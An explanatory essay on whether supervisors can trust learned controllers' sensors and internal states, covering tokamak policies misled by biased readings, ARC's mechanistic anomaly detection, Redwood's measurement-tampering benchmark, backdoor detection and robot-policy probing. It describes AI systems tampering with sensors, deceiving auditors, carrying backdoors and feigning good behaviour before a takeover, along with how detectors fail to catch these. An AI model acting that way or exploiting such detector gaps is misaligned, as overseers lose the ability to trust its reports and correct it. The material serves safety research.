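All these policies depend on their sensors. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, tested what happens when one sensor is wrong. Their simulated policy adjusts the current, heating and height of a plasma to reach a target energy of 270 megajoules (MJ). Halfway through each run, they added a constant error to the energy reading. The true energy at the end follows by subtraction:

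| Error added | Final reading | True energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 272 MJ | 272 MJ |
| +25 MJ | 273 MJ | 248 MJ |
| +50 MJ | 273 MJ | 223 MJ |
| −25 MJ | 271 MJ | 296 MJ |
| −50 MJ | 268 MJ | 318 MJ |

Choi and colleagues fairly conclude that the policy responds to measurements and has not just memorised settings for each target, which they present as a strength. However, the policy also moved the plasma away from the target until the false reading looked right. A supervisor who saw only that reading would have thought the plasma was on target, although nobody had intended to deceive anyone.

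When the reading was too high, the policy reduced the heating. A model of the plasma would predict less energy at the new settings, so a state estimator could have used the commands to detect a conflict between the prediction and the reading. It would still have had to determine whether the model or the sensor was wrong.

### How many sensors can be false

An estimator with several sensors can sometimes work out which one is wrong. Suppose two thermometers in a room show 20 and 35 degrees, and at most one thermometer can be wrong. One of them must be wrong, but the room could be at either temperature. If a third thermometer shows 20 degrees, the room must be at 20, because 35 would require two wrong thermometers.

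The general result applies to linear systems without measurement errors, where up to s sensors may be false, nobody knows which, and the false ones can show anything. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states that the exact state can be recovered if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. A room where one thermometer may be false (s = 1) therefore needs at least three, because one must be left to give the temperature after any two are removed.

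The number is 2s because two states could each explain the same readings if a different group of up to s sensors were false. The sensors outside both groups are genuine in either case, so their readings fit both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. Otherwise, an attacker can choose false readings that make two different states equally plausible.

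The same reasoning applies to sending messages over an unreliable line. If the sender repeats each digit three times, the receiver can correct an error in one copy by taking the majority. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) proves that recovering a state from partly false sensor readings is equivalent to correcting errors in this kind of code.

No number of sensors is enough if half of them are false. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) points out that if s sensors are false and they make up half the total, removing 2s sensors leaves none. Even a majority of true sensors is not always enough. Suppose the leaking tank has one level gauge and two flow meters. A false gauge that always reads 500 litres too high agrees with both meters, because its reading still falls at the right rate. Removing two sensors, the gauge and one meter, leaves a single meter,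 which cannot determine the level. Three level gauges would solve the problem, since each can determine both the level and the leak.

The result also requires the supervisor to know the largest number of sensors that could be false. If two of three thermometers are false and both show 35 degrees, an estimator that allows for only one false reading will give 35 as the true temperature. Adding cameras to the SmartVault may therefore not protect the diamond, because a single flaw in their software could corrupt them all.

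Missing sensor readings are easier to deal with than readings chosen to make a wrong state look right. During training, Sorokin and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the magnetic readings with their average values, so those readings gave no information. In a simulated test with 33 of 114 sensors disabled, the policy's average shape error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained for exactly those failures.

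Plasmas are nonlinear systems. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition of observability with sensors removed to such systems, but engineers still need a model to work out whether a particular machine meets it. A false reading that is only slightly wrong can also be mistaken for ordinary measurement error.

### Where the theory runs out

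State estimation therefore depends on a theory that is accurate enough for the question. The Grad–Shafranov equation is a good basis for finding a plasma's edge, but Wang and colleagues note that it can have more than one solution, although engineers normally assume that it has only one. Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator represented some conditions poorly, so they ended a training run whenever it reached those conditions. This kept the policy from learning to exploit the simulator's mistakes, but only where people knew about them.

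Physics simulators do not predict some other properties of the same plasma well, including how its temperature and rotation vary from centre to edge. Because Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) want to control these properties in the DIII-D tokamak, they trained a neural network on about 16,000 past runs in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*. The records cover more than a decade, during which engineers upgraded the machine's sensors, actuators and walls, so older runs may be a poor guide to how it behaves now.

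Two moments in a run can have similar measurements and still develop differently. The network therefore keeps an internal summary of what has happened so far, which the policy receives as an extra input. Sonker and colleagues found that the summary differs between phases of a run and between confinement modes, so it contains information that a single set of readings may not show. But people need a way to translate the learned model, which has replaced the theory. The summary's numbers have no names or units, so the researchers had to compare them with labelled runs to find out what they represent.

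A fusion plasma is still a favourable case, because physicists agree on what its edge is and have equations that link it to sensor readings. Nobody has comparable equations for determining whether a robber has taken a diamond or whether a household robot has understood an instruction. The supervisor's question may be clear in such cases, but any estimate has to come from a learned model, either the controller's or a separate system's.

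## Tests for sensors that look right for the wrong reason

People may be able to test a learned model's forecasts without translating the model into human terms. In 2022, Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a good-looking forecast arises for the usual reason. When the SmartVault's predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond, the method compares the computation behind that forecast with the computation behind earlier forecasts in cases where the diamond really was there.

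Mark Xu, who developed the method with Christiano, described ordinary anomaly detection, which compares results, in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He gave the example of a factory that measures its products and rejects any that are too far from the average. This would not catch a well-faked picture, because it looks just like a real one, though the computation behind it may be unusual. An input can also be unusual when the computation is not, as when an AI uses the procedure it learned in training to add two numbers larger than any it has seen.

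### From trusted examples to a warning

People first collect trusted examples, in which the diamond appears on camera and they are sure it is really there. A program then looks for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those examples, and flags any new case that the same explanation doesn't cover.

The explanation has to describe how the predictor's weights and inputs produce the picture. "Training rewarded accurate forecasts" would be true but useless, because it applies equally to an accurate forecast of a fake. In an example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a predictor models physics in detail, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because its atoms keep the same arrangement and so reflect light the same way. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation fails because the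 atoms in front of the camera have changed. People don't have to understand the explanation, as long as a program can check it.

Let f(x) measure how strongly the predictor expects a safe-looking diamond in case x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted examples. For a new case x*, the method works out how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the usual explanation accounts for. As an invented example, suppose the average is 0.60 and the new case scores 0.95. If the explanation accounts for 0.33 of the 0.35 difference, nothing seems wrong. If it accounts for only 0.05, something else is producing most of the difference. ARC had no satisfactory definition of an explanation when it proposed the method, and finding one became the main focus of its research.

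### A diamond on a grid

ARC suggested trying the method in a simple simulated world. A robot moves around a grid that contains walls, rocks of various colours and weights, and a diamond on a pressure plate. It can push the rocks and the diamond. The plate measures the weight of whatever is on it, and two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the grid. The predictor receives the starting layout and the robot's moves, and forecasts the readings of all three sensors at every step.

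Suppose the diamond is white and weighs 3 units. The robot can trap the robber behind some rocks, or it can push other objects into place after letting the robber take the diamond.

| At the end | Robot traps the robber | Robot uses substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | White (the diamond) | White (a rock) |
| Camera 2 | White (the diamond) | White (another rock) |
| Pressure plate | 3 units (the diamond) | 3 units (a third rock) |
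| Diamond | On the plate | Off the grid |

In the trusted examples, one object accounts for all three readings, so the predictor only has to determine that the diamond has not moved. It has to track three rocks to forecast the readings in the right-hand column, and the usual explanation does not cover those rocks. A supervisor could therefore reject the plan behind those readings without seeing the grid or understanding the robot's moves. Researchers could check every flag, because the simulation records where the diamond is.

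ARC expected ordinary training to produce an honest reporter in a world this small, where a direct translator should be about as easy to learn as a human simulator. It wanted researchers to use anomaly detection instead, because it hoped that approach would also work in harder cases.

### Two gliders that look like one

ARC's other example uses the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of live and dead cells. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, sensor A watches the cell at (25, 25) and sensor B watches the cell at (75, 75). A glider takes 200 steps to travel the 50 cells diagonally from A to B. In every trusted example where B fires 200 steps after A, one glider has travelled from A to B.

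An agent can also insert gliders at the edges of the grid. With the right timing, two of them produce the same readings, as in this example:

| Step | One glider | Two gliders | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enters at (0, 0) | One enters at (0, 50) | Neither fires |
| 100 | Reaches (25, 25) | It reaches (25, 25) | A fires |
| 200 | Reaches (50, 50) | It leaves at (50, 0), and another enters at (100, 50) | Neither fires |
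| 300 | Reaches (75, 75) | The new glider reaches (75, 75) | B fires |

The sensor readings are the same in both cases, but a predictor's simulation of the grid has a glider in the middle at step 200 in only one of them. The usual explanation depends on that glider, so it fails when the middle is empty.

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a version with the sensors 25 cells apart. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were unrelated, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. It happens more often because a glider's five cells sometimes appear by chance in the random starting pattern and then meet nothing on the way from A to B. To test a new case, a program checks whether both of these events happened in the predictor's simulation.

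A full explanation of the trusted examples would also include rare coincidences, so the program would accept them in new cases. ARC therefore requires an explanation to cover only, say, 99.9% of the link between the sensors. The program searches for an explanation that meets this requirement but does not cover the new case, and raises a flag if it finds one. If gliders account for 99.99% of the link, an explanation based on gliders alone qualifies, so the program flags any case where the link depends on something else.

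This rule could easily flag every case. Almost any new case has some irrelevant feature that was rare in the trusted examples, such as a particular live cell in a far corner. An explanation that applied only when that cell was dead would cover nearly all the trusted examples but not the new case. The glider's path does not depend on that cell, so ARC hoped to exclude such artificial explanations, but it had not settled on a way to do so.

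### Telling tampering from harmless novelty

A test based on a good explanation can still reject a real glider. Gliders from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing them, travel from A to B in the normal way, but the usual explanation does not cover them because it includes how gliders form at the start. In the SmartVault, a detector with this fault would raise a false alarm the first time the AI built a wall against robbers.

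Xu therefore wants to require that the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason, but to allow any reason for its being in the vault. He described a test with two sensors, a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is there in half of the trusted examples, so each sensor detects it 50% of the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would detect it 25% of the time, but they do so 50% of the time because they respond to the same diamond. Suppose also that both sensors falsely report a diamond at the same time in one example in 10,000. An explanation that ignores these double errors still covers 99.98% of the cases in which both report a diamond, so it meets the requirement. It does not cover a new case in which someone has tampered with each sensor separately.

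In Xu's example, a machine has five levers that cost $1 each to pull. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 makes the camera report a diamond, and lever 5 does the same for the scale. A search for the cheapest plan would choose levers 4 and 5 for $2 over the wall for $3. Neither plan appears in the trusted examples. The detector accepts any explanation of each sensor's reading, even a new one, and then checks whether the usual link between the sensors explains why they agree. The wall passes this check because both sensors are responding to the diamond. The detector flags the plan that uses levers 4 and 5 because the two readings have separate causes.

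Filan doubted that anyone could define a mechanism well enough to separate good novelty from bad. He imagined an AI that behaves well every day because it is waiting for day 50, when it plans to take over. Its reasoning on day 50 might be the same as before. Xu replied that if training ends on day 40, the explanation of the AI's good behaviour includes its date check always giving the same result, so the explanation fails when the result changes on day 50.

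By the same logic, the detector might raise a flag every New Year. Xu thought this was acceptable as long as conditions stay much the same and people have time to investigate. After a million clean examples, new kinds of cases should turn up only about once in a million, and people can add any that are harmless to the trusted set.

Emergencies don't allow for this, because if a meteor is heading for Earth, an AI might do something unprecedented to deflect it, or might use the distraction to attack people. In Filan's version, a devil makes the AI play chess for the diamond. Xu conceded that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building walls, which is why he wanted to test only the link between the diamond and the sensors, not the plan that kept the diamond safe.

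Useful changes can affect that link too. Filan asked about an AI that improves the cameras or makes the people watching them more alert. Xu suggested making such changes slowly, so that people can use the old sensors to collect trusted examples for the new ones. If all the cameras changed at once, people would have no reliable way to do this. Xu thought the most likely outcome was that the whole approach would not work at all.

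### Obstacles that remained

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a later essay by a former ARC researcher, is also pessimistic. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to grab the diamond, and the AI's swarm shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. The researcher found it hard to believe that any method would treat this as normal and still flag tampering. They expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while colleagues thought only something stranger would cause them. They couldn't settle this because ARC had no working algorithm to test.

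For unfamiliar situations, ARC's proposal looks for conflicts between sensors, which half-finished tampering tends to produce. If you delete half the actions from an honest plan, the robber may take the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If you delete half the actions from a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty pedestal. People could use the predictor to see what would happen if the AI carried out only parts of a plan, and treat conflicting pictures as a warning. A plan with 20 actions has about a million possible parts (2^20), but the former researcher thought an efficient search could probably handle that many.

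The method has a more serious problem when the robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them. Deleting half of the defence leaves some cameras showing the truth and others a fake, so the method flags an honest plan. According to the essay, ARC had no solution to this. The method may also fail when the AI gets someone else to do the tampering, since leaving out part of such a plan may not produce a conflict.

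The former researcher also doubted that the method would detect a betrayal by an AI that had behaved well only to gain power. Such an AI would betray people for the same reason it had behaved well. A detector that described reasons in such general terms would miss the change, while a more detailed one might flag many harmless cases. The former researcher was most worried that nobody knew what the necessary algorithms would look like.

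### Redwood's tampering benchmark

Other researchers have tested simpler detectors that don't require defining an explanation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents four sets of test cases. One set turns the SmartVault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code that may change the list. Three measurements then check the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond".

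In these programs, the actions are lines of code and the hidden fact is whether the diamond is still in the list. When all three measurements indicate a diamond, the result is a real positive if the diamond is there and a fake positive if it is gone. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code, then tried to turn it into a detector of fake positives. They had 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 others, of which 10% were fake positives. They knew which ones because they had generated the programs, but they used those labels only to score the detectors.

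One of their methods uses the same idea as deleting half of a plan. In some programs the measurements disagree, which suggests that tampering has partly failed. They train a probe to distinguish the model's activations on these programs from its activations on trusted ones, and hope the probe will also respond when tampering has succeeded completely.

The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random real positive as more trustworthy than a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. On stories about AIs with profit targets, some of which deceive an auditor, three kinds of probe beat the baselines but scored far below a probe trained on the right answers. The probe for partly failed tampering also beat the baselines on a set of artificially revised texts.

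No technique beat the baselines on the remaining set, where the task was to find incorrect programs that pass all their tests. The model may have predicted individual test results too poorly for any detector to work well. Its AUROC was only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. The tests in this set also lacked clear signs of failed tampering. In all four sets, the researchers generated the tampering themselves, so the results do not show how well the detectors would work on an AI that had learned to tamper.

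### Two rules in one model

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether detectors could tell which of two rules a model was using. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a question came with a name like Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it came with a name like Bob. The model's actions are its answers, and the hidden fact is the rule behind them, which the researchers know from the name. The two rules often give the same answer, so a supervisor cannot always tell from the answer which one the model used.

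The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. The test then used hard questions with other names, some Alice-like and some not. A human supervisor is in a similar position, able to be sure what happened in easy cases but needing the detector for hard ones.

One detector measures how far the model's activations are from their average on trusted examples, in units of their usual variation. Suppose two activations average 0.8 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a new question gives 0.9 and 0.8, they are 1 and 5 standard deviations away, and the distance is √(1² + 5²), or 5.1. A question that gives 0.9 and 0.4 has a distance of 1.4. The full formula, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for activations that tend to rise and fall together.

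Results varied greatly between tasks and models. These are the average AUROCs across detectors for four of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some detectors separated the two rules perfectly on the addition task, but on the sentiment task the average score was close to chance. Averaged over all the tasks, the best detector trained only on trusted examples scored 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Detectors that could also learn from the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94 and 0.79. Some of the low scores came from models that had barely learned the faulty rule. But Llama had learned it on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did badly there.

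In an earlier version of the data, every normal question had the name Alice and every abnormal one the name Bob, so a detector could score well just by reacting to an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for normal questions and 16 for abnormal ones, detection scores on Mistral fell for most tasks, in some cases sharply. Using several detectors together may not help much, because most of the detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

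### Newer results

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better scores with a method that makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how much each one affects the model's outputs, instead of comparing activations. If the model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a change that disrupts its detection of wings should affect its outputs for all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, but should have less effect on its output for a picture it labels "aeroplane" because of a hidden pattern. The detector flags cases whose responses do not match those of trusted examples.

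The main tests used backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. One language model gave a hostile answer whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98 on this model, while four detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. It also separated the Alice and Bob rules perfectly on addition problems. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so this does not show that the method can learn from easy cases and work on hard ones.

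The method is also slow. Each case took about 12 seconds for a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read the smaller model's activations. A humanoid robot that takes 20 steps a second would complete 520 steps in 26 seconds. Supervisors could use the method to check plans before approving them, but not to check every movement. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method to check the cases it flags.

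### What a flag tells the supervisor

A detector trained only on trusted examples needs no examples of misbehaviour, so it could in principle react to tampering that nobody has thought of. By contrast, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its monitor partly on a model that has learned to exploit flaws in its reward, which requires people to know what kind of misbehaviour they are looking for. Training only on trusted examples also avoids ontology mismatch, because people define what is normal by choosing examples, without having to name anything in the AI's world model.

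The trusted examples therefore have to be free of tampering. If people unknowingly include enough cases of it, the detector will learn to accept it. In an image test by Keenan and colleagues, the AUROC of their basic method fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when pictures with the hidden trigger made up 5% of the trusted set.

A flag gives the supervisor a reason to reject a plan or look more closely, but it does not show whether the diamond is gone. Suppose 10 plans out of 10,000 involve tampering, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It raises about 509 flags, of which only 9, or 1.8%, are for tampering. Someone has to investigate all 509 without knowing what to look for. If they had an answer such as "a screen is covering camera 2", they could go to the camera and check.

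*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a false reading from a change in the process that the sensor measures. If a tank's level gauge breaks, only the reading changes, whereas a leak also changes everything that depends on the water level. This is harder to distinguish when a controller acts on the readings, because a false reading then affects the machine too. The method also needs a diagram of named variables and the causes that connect them. Engineers can draw one for a water tank, but for a learned model they would first have to find which of its activations represent the water level.

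## Robot arms: reading the state a policy represents

Researchers have had some success finding activations in robot-arm policies that represent named facts, partly because a simulator records where every object is and so provides the right answers. They have also found that a policy can represent a fact accurately but hardly use it.

### From a picture and a sentence to motor commands

A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text on the internet, and train it further to imitate recordings of skilled robot operation. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs seven numbers at each step: three to change the gripper's position, three to change its angle, and one to open or close it.

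Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that models such as OpenVLA produce these numbers by reusing parts of their vocabulary. A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers reassign some rarely used tokens to actions, so a token that once stood for an obscure fragment of text may now stand for a small movement to the left.

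Two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, have a separate network for movement, called an action expert. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes how it works. The action expert receives the processed images and instruction, starts from random numbers, and corrects them until they form a short sequence of actions. Developers train the network by mixing a demonstrated action with random noise and having it predict the difference between the two. If the random value is 0.9 and the demonstrated one is 0.1, the right output is −0.8. The robot might then apply that correction in ten steps of −0.08.

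Training only teaches the model to match the demonstrated movements, and the recordings contain no reasons for them. Unlike a model trained to state its reasons, OpenVLA does not output language. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* that researchers therefore cannot question it in words and have to look at its activations.

### Named facts on a screen

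Lu and colleagues trained probes to convert OpenVLA's activations into named facts. In their ten simulated tasks, an arm picks up one of two black bowls and puts it on a plate. At each step, a program used the simulator's record to check 224 facts about the objects, such as whether bowl 1 was on the plate. It also checked 12 facts about the action, such as whether the gripper held bowl 1 or should move towards the plate. The researchers ran each task until OpenVLA succeeded five times, then trained probes on each of its 33 layers. On runs left out of training, the probes were more than 90% accurate for most layers.

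Lu and colleagues also built a live display that shows the camera picture next to a list of facts, which turn green when they become true and red when they become false. People chose the words, and the activations determine which facts the display shows as true. A separate reasoning program receives the same list and could detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in a drawer. Lu and colleagues left intervention by the program for later work.

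The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Lu and colleagues kept facts that were true in 1% to 99% of the training steps. If a fact is true in 5% of steps, a probe that always answers "false" is 95% accurate. The probes did learn more than this, since a constant answer would score the same on every layer and the first-layer probes did much worse. But Lu and colleagues note that their data varied too little, which made the task much easier. Apart from the two bowls, the objects always started in the same places, and the arm always put a black bowl on the plate.

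### Forecasting how the scene will change

The bowl display describes the present, most of which a supervisor could see on camera. To approve or reject a movement, the supervisor needs to know what will happen next. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenVLA's activations contain a forecast, using 400 simulated episodes, 100 from each of four sets of tasks.

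Before OpenVLA's language model processes an image, another network turns it into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe parts of the picture. Molinari and colleagues averaged these into one list for each moment and subtracted the present list from a later one. They trained probes to predict this difference from the activations. Their score, R², is the share of the variation that a probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average. These are the best results on test data:

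| Steps ahead | Long tasks | Varied goals | Varied objects | Varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Forecasts one step ahead are poor because the scene barely changes in one step, and most of the difference is noise.

A probe might learn to forecast even if the model contained no forecast. To check this, the researchers trained other probes on the raw embeddings of the current image. Probes with access to the activations did better on all four sets and at every distance, usually by more than the margin of error. In 12 of the 16 cases in the table, the best probe used both the embeddings and the activations.

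Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, but the evidence also fits a simpler explanation. Unlike the raw embeddings, the activations contain information about the movement the model is about to command. If the arm is about to move left, it will soon appear further left in the picture, and a probe can learn that rule without using any information the model has about bowls or drawers.

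The researchers propose letting a person use the forecast to approve or reject an action before the arm takes it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features people can often name, would translate the predicted change for that person. If the arm was about to pick up a mug, the "mug" feature would weaken in the part of the picture that shows the table and strengthen near the gripper.

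They tested only the first stage of this plan, the probe, and did not train the sparse autoencoder. Because they averaged each image into one list of numbers, their forecasts cannot show where in the picture anything will change. So far, the forecast is a list of numbers in the model's internal representation, no easier for a supervisor to read than the motor commands.

### Turning up "slow"

A model trained on robot movements keeps some of the human vocabulary from its earlier training. Häon and colleagues studied neurons that each add a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's computation. They compared each list with the model's vocabulary to find the tokens it made more likely. In the vision-language model underlying π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, one neuron favoured "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". The researchers sampled ten neurons from every layer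 and found recognisable patterns about as often in π0 as in the original model. Training on robot movements had converted less than a quarter of the neurons to predicting actions.

To test whether neurons that favour the words "slow" or "fast" affect the arm's speed, the researchers set groups of them to a fixed value while the model ran. In simulation, turning up "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's arm move 28% further on average than turning up "slow" ones.

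The researchers also tried this with a version of π0 on a real arm. The arm followed the unaltered commands while they recorded the movements the altered model would have made. When the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, turning up "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. In a second task with a toy seal, turning up "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Turning up "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect in either task. Adding the words to the instruction changed the movements less than turning up the neurons did.

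These experiments give better evidence of what controls the arm than a probe does, because the researchers changed the activations and measured the result. But a person's label for a group of neurons may not match everything the group does. Häon and colleagues warn that one group could combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

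### Asking for the milk

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy acts on a fact that a probe can read from it. Each simulated scene had several groceries on a table and normally came with one instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". They left the scene unchanged and replaced "ketchup" in the instruction with another object in view, such as the milk.

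The test covered π0.5, GR00T N1.7, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The last two had also learned to predict video, like the humanoid of Qin and colleagues. The researchers counted how often the arm clearly tried to reach each object and how often it completed the task with it. They repeated the test with π0.5 and GR00T on real arms in six scenes.

| Policy | Went for requested object | Went for original object | Completed task with requested object | Completed task with original object |
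|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real arm | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real arm | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

Learning to predict video did not help. FastWAM completed the original grocery task in 87% of trials even when the instruction was an unrelated sentence made of random words. A likely cause is that robot training data often pair a scene with only one task. If one arrangement of groceries always comes with the ketchup instruction, a policy that ignores the words scores as well as one that follows them.

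Language still had some effect on the policies. On another set of tasks, with different goals, unrelated sentences cut GR00T's success rate from 97.5% to 4.0%. Jiang and colleagues also converted activations from the middle of the computation into provisional actions. These actions changed when the instruction named another visible object, but usually not enough to send the arm to it.

The researchers then trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T. They averaged the activations for the words of the instruction and fitted a linear formula to identify the requested object from that average. They used 60 combinations of scene and instruction in simulation and 36 in the real scenes. On examples left out of training, the probes identified the requested object with essentially perfect accuracy, and separate probes identified the scene almost as well.

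The near-perfect score is less surprising because the probes used the activations for the instruction's words. When the instruction contains the word "milk", a probe may only be detecting that word. Jiang and colleagues state that the result does not show that the policy has connected the word to the right carton. In one of their examples, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the activations for the object's name still drew mostly on the part of the image that showed the tomato sauce. The arm picked up the tomato sauce both times.

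They also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the actions. On the real arms, the instruction made up about 10% of the contribution in π0.5 and 14% in GR00T. The rest came from the images and the robot's own position. This does not prove that the instruction's small share causes the failure, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

### Why a correct readout can mislead

Suppose a supervisor has a screen that shows the probe's answer under the label "target":

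| | Usual instruction: ketchup | Changed instruction: milk |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Ketchup | Milk |
| Object the arm usually goes for | Ketchup | Ketchup |

The screen shows the instruction correctly in both columns, but the supervisor wants to know what the arm will pick up. With the usual instructions, GR00T succeeded in 98.5% of the simulated grocery tasks, so the screen would have seemed to forecast the arm's behaviour almost perfectly. After the change, its forecast would have been right in about 1% of trials. The light at Three Mile Island misled operators in the same way, because it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. Even when the screen's forecast is right, it is of little use, since the supervisor already knows the instruction.

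A better probe would be trained to predict which object the arm actually approaches. Its training data would have to include runs in which the arm approaches a different object from the one requested, because otherwise a probe for the requested object would fit equally well. Lu and colleagues trained theirs only on successful runs, so their probe for "should move towards bowl 1" may detect which bowl the instruction described. Its accuracy on other successful runs could not rule this out.

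Researchers can also test directly whether information affects the actions. Wulff and Cangelosi ran π0.5 and GR00T with an altered instruction, then replaced the activations at one layer with those from the original instruction. If this brings the output back towards the demonstrated movement, the layer carries information that the policy uses. Both models reacted strongly to a missing instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene. So a probe for "left" is more likely than a probe for the named object to reveal something that drives the arm. The test shows only that the words affect the policy, which can react to "left" and still move the wrong way.

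### Predicting what a movement will do

Instead of asking what the policy is aiming for, a supervisor can ask what a proposed movement will do to a physical quantity, such as the height of a mug. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, work out when a linear formula can answer this. An ordinary probe, with a fixed weight for each activation, can give the mug's present height, but the height a moment from now also depends on what the arm does. Their probe therefore uses weights that change with the proposed actions:

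future value = λ(x) · γ(u)

Here λ(x) is the list of activations in situation x, and γ(u) is the list of weights for action sequence u. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

A small vehicle that can drive and turn is one example. At small angles, its sideways speed is roughly its heading times its forward speed. Suppose it starts at sideways position 0 with a heading of 0.1, then turns by another 0.3 and drives 2 metres. The situation is (0, 0.1, 1), and the weights for these actions are (1, 2, 0.6). The first weight keeps the starting position, the second is the distance driven, and the third is the extra turn times the distance driven after it. The product is 0 + 0.2 + 0.6, so the vehicle ends up 0.8 metres to the side. The weights have to reflect the order of the actions as well as their totals. If the vehicle drives first and turns afterwards,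 the third weight is 0 and the final sideways position is 0.2 metres.

Jeong and colleagues prove that a representation with this property exists for any finite set of physical quantities and any margin of error, under technical conditions on how the machine responds to commands. It may need a very long list of numbers. They do not prove that training will produce such a representation, so they looked for one in a version of OpenVLA that plans eight actions at a time.

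The simulated task was to put two mugs on two plates. From each of 404 situations, the researchers tried 32 different action sequences and recorded where the mugs went. The probe receives the proposed actions and must predict their effect, which avoids the problem with the earlier forecasts. On new episodes, it predicted how far the mugs would move with an R² of 0.90 to 0.98. A version that treated each sequence as having the same effect in every situation scored 0.80 to 0.95, so the activations contain information about how the effect depends on the situation.

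An ordinary probe read the mugs' present heights with an R² of about 0.96 but scored only 0.62 to 0.64 for their heights after the movement. Including the actions raised the latter score to about 0.95. For one horizontal position of the yellow-and-white mug, the score after the movement was 0.59 even with the actions, mainly because the probe could not read the mug's present position well.

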